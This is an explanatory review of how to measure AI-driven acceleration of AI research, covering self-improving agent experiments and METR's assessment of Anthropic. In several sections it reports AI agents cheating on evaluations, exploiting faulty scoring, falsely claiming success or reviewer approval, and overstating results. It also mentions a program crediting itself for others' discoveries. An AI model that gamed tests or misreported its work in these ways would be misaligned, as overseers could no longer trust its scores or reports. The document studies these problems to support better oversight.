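| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

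Even a low rate of cheating is a problem when a laboratory keeps only the best result. If each run has an independent 4.1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of 100 runs cheats is about 98%, and at a rate of 0.8% it is still 55%. Since cheating tends to produce high scores, the top-scoring run is more likely to have cheated than a randomly chosen one. The rates on a laboratory's own experiments could be higher or lower than Gray Swan's, depending on how easy its tests are to exploit.

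*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. That rate can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's figures because the tasks and definitions differ.

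Detecting cheating usually means reading the record of what the agent did, because the score alone won't reveal it. NIST, the American standards agency, used an AI tool to search transcripts of past evaluations and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. Human confirmation removes false alarms but can't recover cases the tool missed. If a tool finds 80% of the cheating, a measured rate of 4% means a true rate of 5%. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code their agents had saved, and found no significant cheating. Reading the records directly takes far longer, but it lets reviewers notice things nobody told a tool to look for.

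Agents can also report success falsely after an honest attempt. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. In Epoch AI's test of method invention, Owen and Bye found that both agents overstated their results in their write-ups. An evaluator that reads only the agent's summary will miss these misrepresentations, so it needs the original logs and a way to rerun the work.

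### Scoring this stage

Three figures would show how far a laboratory has automated evaluation and whether the automation can be trusted.

The **share of keep-or-drop decisions that AI makes** should cover the changes that could enter the next model. If people approve all 200 of an AI's recommendations without rerunning anything, the AI is in effect making the decisions, even if they sign off on each one. The laboratory could test whether reviewers are exercising judgment by adding a few known bad changes to the queue and counting how many they reject.

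The **share that independent experts later overturn** should be reported separately for changes that the AI kept and changes that it dropped. Suppose an AI keeps 10 changes and drops 190, and experts overturn five decisions in each group. The overall rate is only 5%, but half of the changes that entered the next model should have been dropped. The experts should not know what the AI decided, and two experts should review some of the decisions, since even good reviewers disagree. The sample also has to be large, because if experts overturn 10 of 50 randomly chosen decisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

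The last figure is **whether the system can alter its own test**. An auditor should check whether the AI can edit the grading program, see the hidden answers, choose the judge, change the pass mark or rewrite the record of results. RSI Bench prevents some of this by copying only the submission into a clean grading environment. Huxiu recounts an early example from EURISKO, a 1981 program that revised its own rules. EURISKO produced a rule that added its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries, and the rule's usefulness score rose almost to the maximum though it had discovered nothing important. If an AI can alter its test, a low overturn rate is reassuring only when the experts worked from records that the AI could not change.

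## Testing whether an improved system is better at improving

Suppose an AI agent rewrites its own code and its score on a coding test rises from 20 to 30. The agent has become better at coding, but this result doesn't show whether it has also become better at rewriting agents. To find out, a researcher needs a fair way to compare how well at least two systems rewrite agents.

Running more rounds doesn't show whether an agent is getting better at improving. If the second rewrite adds 8 points and the third adds 5, the agent may be getting worse at improving, or the easy gains may be running out. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) prove in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that no number of runs can distinguish these explanations if each improver works only on its own system. In their example, two systems both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If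 an early improver works on the first system and a later improver works on the second, the later one looks eight times as good, even though both are equally skilled.

### An equal start for every generation

The solution is to give every generation the same job:

1. Save each generation of the agent, along with one starting system.
2. Give each generation an identical copy of the starting system and the same budget for improving it.
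3. Score the results on hidden tasks that played no part in choosing the changes.
4. Repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the average gains.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Generation | Its own score | Score after it improves the starting system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 11 |
| 2 | 38 | 31 | 11 |

The agents' own scores nearly double, so the loop has produced better agents. But generation 2 improves the starting system by only one point more than generation 0 did. The ability to improve rose by a tenth in the first round and did not rise in the second.

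Even that one-point difference could be luck. If repeat runs of the same improver vary with a standard deviation of two points, a laboratory needs about 63 runs of each improver for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference. For a four-point difference, about five runs of each are enough. Since every run is a complete improvement process, confirming a small difference takes a lot of compute.

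The result also applies only to the starting system that was tested. An improver that is good at repairing basic faults may do well with a weak system and add nothing to a strong one, so it is worth testing it on both. Even a clear rise in the improver's ability doesn't put the feedback gain above one if the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster.

Researchers rarely compare an earlier and a later improver using identical starting systems and equal budgets. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only four made this one. In three of the four, the later improver did better. In MetaRSI, for example, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system's score and the updated one added 7.2. In the fourth, STOP, the self-improved improver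 helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Improvers can therefore get better, at least over a few rounds, but the gain may depend on the model they run on.

RSI Bench similarly starts every model from the same baselines. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on it, so the newer model is better at improving the same code, but the benchmark can't show how much of that progress came from earlier models and how much from OpenAI's staff and chips. Researchers have mostly used smaller systems to study loops that supply their own improvements.

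### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Goedel Machines* describes a theoretical program that searches for proofs about its own code and rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests.

The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each iteration, the search program picks an agent from an archive. That agent examines records of its test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The search program favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked.

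After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Part of the gain may come from the extra computing that multiple attempts use.

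Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed. They used 50 Polyglot tasks for these comparisons, so the full system's score differs from the one above.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Search always picks the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30% |
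| No archive, only the latest version | 23% | 14% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because a bad edit became the basis for every later one. Some ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

When the starting agent made every change, the system still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so about three-fifths of the progress didn't require a better improver. The rest is evidence that self-modification helped. It is probably not luck, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. But the improvers didn't all start from the same code. Later agents in the full system edited later code, which may have been easier to improve.

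A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred what Zhang and colleagues call "significant API costs". The archive rules, the method of choosing parents, the benchmarks and the language model all stayed fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made every edit, so the agents could only learn to use the same model better.

Some of the evolved agents' changes also helped with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. With the same model, it scored 36.8% and the starting agent scored 35.6%, so most of its changes seem to have compensated for weaknesses of the model it evolved with.

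### Good coders and good ancestors

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving agents, since both are coding work. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA, so an agent's score accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score.

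The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses which agent to modify by the record of its whole family:

estimated productivity = tests passed by the agent and its descendants ÷ tests they attempted.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests and its descendants pass 40 of 100, while agent B passes 25 of 50 and its descendants pass 65 of 100. A scores higher than B, but the combined pass rate for an agent and its descendants is 47% for A and 60% for B, so the search is more likely to continue from B.

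With 800 task attempts each, the new method raised an agent's score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The difference in processor time is more impressive, with the new method using 517 hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231.

A longer run of 8,000 attempts, enough for roughly 220 agents under the method's rules, raised the score on the full set of 500 tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. On unseen tasks, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. The evolved agent thus did about the same as a leading human-designed agent using the same model, which scored 39.6%.

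A family's record comes closer to measuring skill at improvement than a single agent's score does. However, descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so a family may succeed more because of a good starting point than because of skilled editing. Wang and colleagues did not give different generations the same system to improve, which would have separated the two explanations.

### Two tests of the improver itself

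In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this separation possible. A hyperagent has one part that does tasks and another that makes improvements, and the improving part can edit both. The researchers ran the agents for 100 iterations on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze the improving part and gave it 50 iterations to produce a better grader.

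| Carried over from the earlier run | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Part that does the tasks | 0.10 |
| Part that makes improvements | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

These are medians of five runs. Starting from the same original grader, the experienced improver gained 0.62 and the original improver gained nothing. This answers an objection from Chen and colleagues, who had not counted *Hyperagents* as an equal-start test because the transfer experiment moved both parts together.

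The gain is smaller than it looks, though. The original grader scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so the first improvement was to fix the format, which the original improver usually failed to do. The test is good evidence that one improver could make this fix and the other usually couldn't, but weaker evidence about harder improvements.

A longer experiment supports this caution. With 200 iterations and the freedom to edit itself, the original improver reached an accuracy of 0.61, while the experienced one reached 0.64. The difference was not statistically significant. Experience seems to have saved time without clearly raising the final accuracy. A human-designed grader scored 0.67 on the same test.

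AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, improves an agent that does machine-learning research. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites of the agent and accepted seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A human-engineered version of AIDE, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all the rewrites, so the agent being improved did not propose any of them.

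The number of accepted rewrites is poor evidence of progress. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a search tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far, noise alone will lead it to accept 4.2 on average, and seven or more about 11% of the time. The first AIDE² run accepted seven and two further runs accepted two and four, so the average was 4.3, almost exactly what chance would produce.

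The results on outside tests are more convincing. The final agent beat the original on four benchmarks not used in selection, including one on weather forecasting, a subject the selection tasks didn't cover. On a separate set of tasks, it exploited faulty scoring in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the original. But one of its new rules had survived in the code without doing anything, like the padding in Tierra's programs. The rule was meant to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores, but it never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it.

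The researchers then ran what they call an ignition test. They had the evolved agent accepted at step 47 and the human-engineered agent each try to improve copies of the evolved agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent as improver and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The evolved agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-engineered agent, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because each improver had only three runs. They also didn't test the original agent as an improver, so the experiment can't show whether the loop had made its agent better at improving agents.

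### What a flat curve means

A plateau in these experiments can come from a fixed model, a fixed benchmark or a fixed budget. Changing one at a time can help identify the cause.

Putting a stronger model into the finished agent shows whether the model was limiting its score. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-5, their agent's score on unseen tasks rose from 40.1% to 48.8%, a gain of 8.7 points, compared with 5.3 from the whole evolutionary run. This doesn't show that the loop would have kept producing improvements with a stronger model. To test that, researchers would have to restart the loop with one.

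An agent's scores can level off because the benchmark has few unsolved tasks left. Chen and colleagues describe the Mendel Gödel Machine, which raised its score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. Only about four tasks remained, so its curve had to flatten regardless of the agent's ability. The same agent gained only 10 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it had not trained on, so most of its 42-point gain on Polyglot did not carry over.

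A system's grade can also keep rising after its general ability has leveled off. AIDE²'s grade continued to rise after step 47, but the agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks. Some of the later progress may have been specific to the tasks used for selection.

A fixed budget limits both how long a run lasts and how much each attempt can spend. The Darwin Gödel Machine stopped after 80 iterations, and the paper leaves open whether it would have kept improving. AIDE² offers a little more evidence, because the ignition test in effect restarted the search six times from step 47. Those runs ended at about 0.78 on average, as the original run did, whereas new runs in Avida sometimes went far past the old ceiling. The AIDE² result suggests a shared limit rather than one unlucky search, although individual runs varied considerably. No AIDE² run had a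 stronger model, new tasks or more money per task, so the cause is still unknown. As with Geb, raising only one limit might leave another in place.

More rounds can make a system worse. In one of the cases Chen and colleagues collected, DataFoundry did best after two rounds, and its score on financial tasks fell from 66.1 to 58.3 in the third.

### Unfreezing the model

On the optimistic reading, these loops level off because they can change only the code around a frozen model. If an agent could also retrain the model, each generation would be better at the next round of editing. The large gains from substituting a better model support the claim that the frozen model limits these loops. Zhang and colleagues suggest having the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite its own training program.

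Others think a self-improvement loop might continue even with a frozen model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off when the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, and hypothesises that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge that set. A new debugging tool, for example, might let the agent find faults it could not find before. The paper proposes testing this by varying the scaffold while holding the model fixed. Some agents already change their tools during a task, such as Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An auditor who tests a system only after its model has been retrained would miss any improvement made this way.

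Some loops that do change the model have also stalled. R-Zero's scores fell after the third round. Chen and colleagues report that successive rounds of ECG-RSI, which interprets heart recordings and modifies its data and training pipeline, added 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on outside benchmarks. Letting the model change removes one limit, but the data, the evaluation or the improver may then limit progress.

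Agents are also still poor at redesigning how models learn. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours on one chip to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. A separate program then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result on a measure the agents couldn't see. A score of 0.1 meant matching the project's original algorithm, and 1.0 meant a theoretically perfect result.

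The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, about 7% of the way from the original algorithm's score to a perfect score. Claude Opus 5, the best system, averaged 0.250, or about 17% of the way. More than 40% of the attempts did worse than the original. As on RSI Bench, an unreachable top score makes the averages look worse, but it doesn't affect how many attempts scored below the original.

The agents often avoided the main problem. Of 263 submissions that made a recognisable change, 141 adjusted things like the length of training and left the learning method alone. These averaged 0.126, compared with 0.226 for the other 122. Stronger systems were more likely to attempt changes to the learning method, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of attempting them. With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%, so part of the problem may be a tendency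 not to try.

Chi and colleagues tested one round of improvement, using models available in August 2026. They did not test whether the resulting models were better at making the next change. Supporting the optimistic reading would require a loop that retrains its own model for several generations. Each generation would then try to improve the same older training recipe, with the same budget and hidden tasks. If the models' scores rose but their gains on that recipe stayed the same, retraining would have produced better models that were no better at making improvements.

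## Measuring acceleration inside an AI company

Tests of single agents can't show whether AI is speeding up a whole company. To find out, someone has to measure how fast the company is progressing, estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, and work out how much of the difference came from extra staff and chips. Most of the records needed for this are private, so outsiders depend on what the company lets them see.

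### Fourteen indicators

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics in four groups. Each can mislead in its own way.

| Group | Metric | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks | How much of the work AI could do | Tests leave out vague goals and teamwork, and models soon reach the top |
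| Experiments | AI alone against people and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Experiments | Staged sabotage by AI | Whether oversight would catch it | AI may act differently when nobody told it to misbehave |
| Experiments | Misalignment tests | How much oversight AI needs | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| Experiments | Compute needed for a fixed score | The pace of progress | It gives neither the cause nor the best possible score |
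| Surveys | Staff estimates of AI's help | Where AI saves time | People misjudge their own speed |
| Surveys | AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI influences the company's direction | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing work to checking AI's | Time spent is not output |
| Operations | Defects in AI's work | Whether review keeps up | Reviewers may be worse at spotting AI's errors than people's |
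| Operations | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight AI needs | The best-hidden attempts go uncounted |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI replaces people | Hiring may rise until automation is complete |
| Organisation | How the company divides its compute | Growth in the use of AI labour | Wasteful agents also use more compute |
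| Organisation | Compute as a share of research spending | A shift from people to machines | Larger training runs have the same effect |
| Organisation | What AI may do without approval | How independently AI works | Permission is not the same as use |

Most of these metrics are about how much AI does or how well people oversee it. Chan and colleagues connect five of them with the pace of progress, but only one of the five, the compute needed to reach a fixed score, measures that pace directly. Even that measure is incomplete, because the compute needed to reach 50% on a benchmark could fall every year while the best achievable score stayed at 75%.

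Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, a company might find that its internal use of AI had grown tenfold while its efficiency improved no faster than before, which would mean that AI was automating work without accelerating progress. They also suggest asking safety teams and capability teams the same questions, since AI might speed up one kind of research more than the other.

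Anthropic has begun to publish figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. The compute figures would help explain a change in speed, though none of the figures measures speed itself.

Scores on research tasks are the easiest of the 14 to collect, but they are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

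### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Asking researchers how much AI helps them takes little effort and covers work that no benchmark includes, but people's estimates can be badly wrong. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own software projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

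AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR (2026) reported newer data on developers in February. By that time, the trial had become difficult to repeat, because many developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Although surveys probably overstate AI's benefit, trials may now understate it if the omitted tasks are the ones where AI helps most.

The wording of the question also matters. In a survey from May, METR (2026) asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the gain in value were only 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because a researcher who finishes a week's analysis in two days may spend the other three on analyses that weren't worth doing before. Respondents thought AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March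 2026. If their bias stayed the same, that rise is more informative than either figure alone, but nobody knows whether it did.

Surveys inside AI companies have further problems. When Anthropic asked 16 people how much Claude Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity, the answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it gave little evidence about risk. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no".

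Even an accurate report of a "fourfold" productivity gain could mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it strictly: AI assistance must be worth as much to the company as having staff who do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought it very unlikely that Claude Mythos Preview had produced a gain that large and guessed that the multiplier was about 1.55. Someone who writes code four times as fast but spends most of the day on other things could honestly report a "fourfold" gain and still fall well short of that definition.

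Records of output avoid the problem of self-report, but interpreting them requires other assumptions. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity.

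### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of AI R&D acceleration at a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

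Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR did learn when each model became available to most employees. This date is better than the public release date for studying feedback, because a model can start helping to develop its successor months before customers see it, and some models never reach customers.

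METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth between March 2024 and October 2025 with its growth since then.

| Calculation | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

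On the main estimate, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one. The confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores but not for possible errors in the method. Other choices of method give a wider range of estimates, with almost no acceleration at the low end. METR calls the result highly uncertain and says a true acceleration factor near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

METR gives two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration comes from a mistaken starting point. For example, if Anthropic's index had really been rising by 13 points a year before October 2025, instead of the measured 10, a recent rise of 19 points a year would be a factor of 1.5, not 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case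 including those competitors distorts the comparison.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models also make it hard to explain the data as a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, which was a possible explanation with public models alone.

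*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggested that Mythos Preview might belong to a new, larger class of model, or that Anthropic might tune its models to its internal benchmarks. METR's access helps address the first possibility, since METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The second is harder to dismiss because the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely index scores follow capability in messier work.

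METR tentatively credits AI with most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. That is a share of the increase in progress, not of all the research. If research used to produce one unit of progress a year and now produces 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72 units, which is about 38% of the year's progress. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so AI's share may have changed during the year.

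The same assessment found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". This limit is compatible with a large acceleration, since AI can speed up research by helping people with most of their tasks even if it can't complete the hardest ones alone.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

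Readers can therefore check only the weaker half of the case, which consists mainly of a benchmark trend whose size depends on the method. According to Cotra, the reasons for crediting AI with about 80% of the acceleration were redacted. METR's analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted, but its conclusion is public. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises that conclusion as finding nothing obvious to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

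The redacted evidence may not be decisive either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Brinsa reports that "most" of the METR staff on the project thought a rate about twice the old one was likely. Another team with the same data might reach a different figure.

METR disclosed some possible sources of bias. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic now plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, which would at least allow one team to check another's reading of the private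 data.

### Labour, compute and the credit for acceleration

Models improve through larger training runs and better software, which includes algorithms, data and training methods. If models improve faster than before but the growth of training compute hasn't sped up, faster software progress is the main remaining explanation. But software progress needs both labour and experiment compute, and a company can increase both at once.

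Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt to divide the credit:

pace of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is labour, from people and AI combined, and C is experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, making software progress *a* times as fast takes a labour uplift of a^(1/0.55), or roughly a^1.8. If the company increases experiment compute by the same factor as labour, the exponents add up to one, and an uplift of only *a* is enough.

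| Acceleration of software progress | Labour uplift needed, experiment compute on its old path | Labour uplift needed, experiment compute rising equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 6.5 | 2.8 |

The last row assumes that training compute normally supplies half of all progress. Training compute and software each used to add one unit a year, for a total of two. At 1.9 times the old pace, the total is 3.8, so if training compute still adds one unit, software must add 2.8. Even if METR's main estimate is correct, it could therefore imply a labour uplift of anything from 1.9 to 6.5.

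Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues for a larger figure. Cotra reasons that software progress must be two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Labour and experiment compute have equal exponents in Cotra's version of the formula, so the labour uplift is the square of that speedup, or about four to nine. Because faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner, Cotra suggests that the present uplift may be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

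The match between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and staff reports have the faults described above. A tenfold uplift would mean each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is more than ten extra colleagues could usually achieve. The main objection is to the assumption about compute.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because they have more ideas to test. If AI doubles labour and the company doubles experiment compute to match, software progress also doubles. The extra labour contributes a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute contributes 2^0.45, or 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%.

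Applying this division to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% unexplained. If software progress is 1.9 times as fast, these shares correspond to factors of about 1.33 for AI labour, 1.26 for compute and 1.14 for everything else. The labour uplift would then be about 1.7. Much of the gap between 1.7 and Cotra's ten depends on whether extra experiment compute supplied part of the acceleration, and the public evidence isn't enough to settle that.

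The weakest step in Tadepalli's argument is its treatment of the price of compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, explains that the argument assumes each additional unit costs the same. Extra chips may instead be expensive, or have to be taken from training runs and paying customers. The company would then increase experiment compute less than labour, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. By Tadepalli's figures, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. AI's share could also be higher if Anthropic was slow to move its chips, but it would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

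METR's published findings are compatible with this explanation. Ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. METR also expects no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next year, which Tadepalli interprets as a sign that Anthropic can increase its supply. One researcher told METR that code no longer limited the work and that only ideas and compute did. That fits Tadepalli's account, but it is one person's view.

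Spending data are too broad to decide between the two accounts. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but this includes more than experiments. Growth in compute explains an acceleration only if that growth sped up, so deciding between the accounts would take figures for experiment compute alone, before and after October 2025.

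Part of the dispute is about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic lost AI assistance but kept all its present chips, only the gain from labour would disappear, so AI would get the smaller share of the credit. But if Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI gave it more to test, removing AI would remove those chips too, and AI would get credit for both gains. An auditor should report both comparisons, because the first suits a government considering limits on experiment compute, which Tadepalli's result favours, and the second suits someone asking how much faster AI has made the company as a whole.

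### Whether Anthropic had doubled its pace

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at roughly twice the earlier rate of progress, so the difference between a 1.9-fold and a 2.1-fold speedup has practical consequences. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was also less confident in this assessment than before, because models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

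The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

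In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

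Much of this disagreement is within the margin of error, since an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to separate 1.97 from 2.03. The two estimates also use different baselines. Benzinga describes the August estimate as a comparison with the pace that research would have had without AI, while METR's main estimate in November compared recent progress with past progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old one. Progress with AI would then be only about 1.6 times as fast as progress without it.

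The choice of earlier period also matters. METR compared recent growth with that of a 19-month period, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress was faster during part of those 19 months, or AI was already helping by the end of them, the two baselines differ. METR's result is good evidence that Anthropic was near the threshold, but it doesn't establish whether the company was above or below it. When a central estimate is this close to a threshold, the company should at least publish the range, since readers can't tell from the word "below" how small the gap is.

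### Perplexity as a yardstick

All of these estimates depend on an index built from benchmarks that models are starting to saturate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should track a different measure, perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. They would measure it after the main phase of training and before any reinforcement learning. He wants companies to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and to cross each one only when they can monitor AI behaviour well enough.

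OpenAI has kept such a record since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has used internal code that it keeps out of the models' training data as a hidden test. The usual measure is loss, the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments of text.

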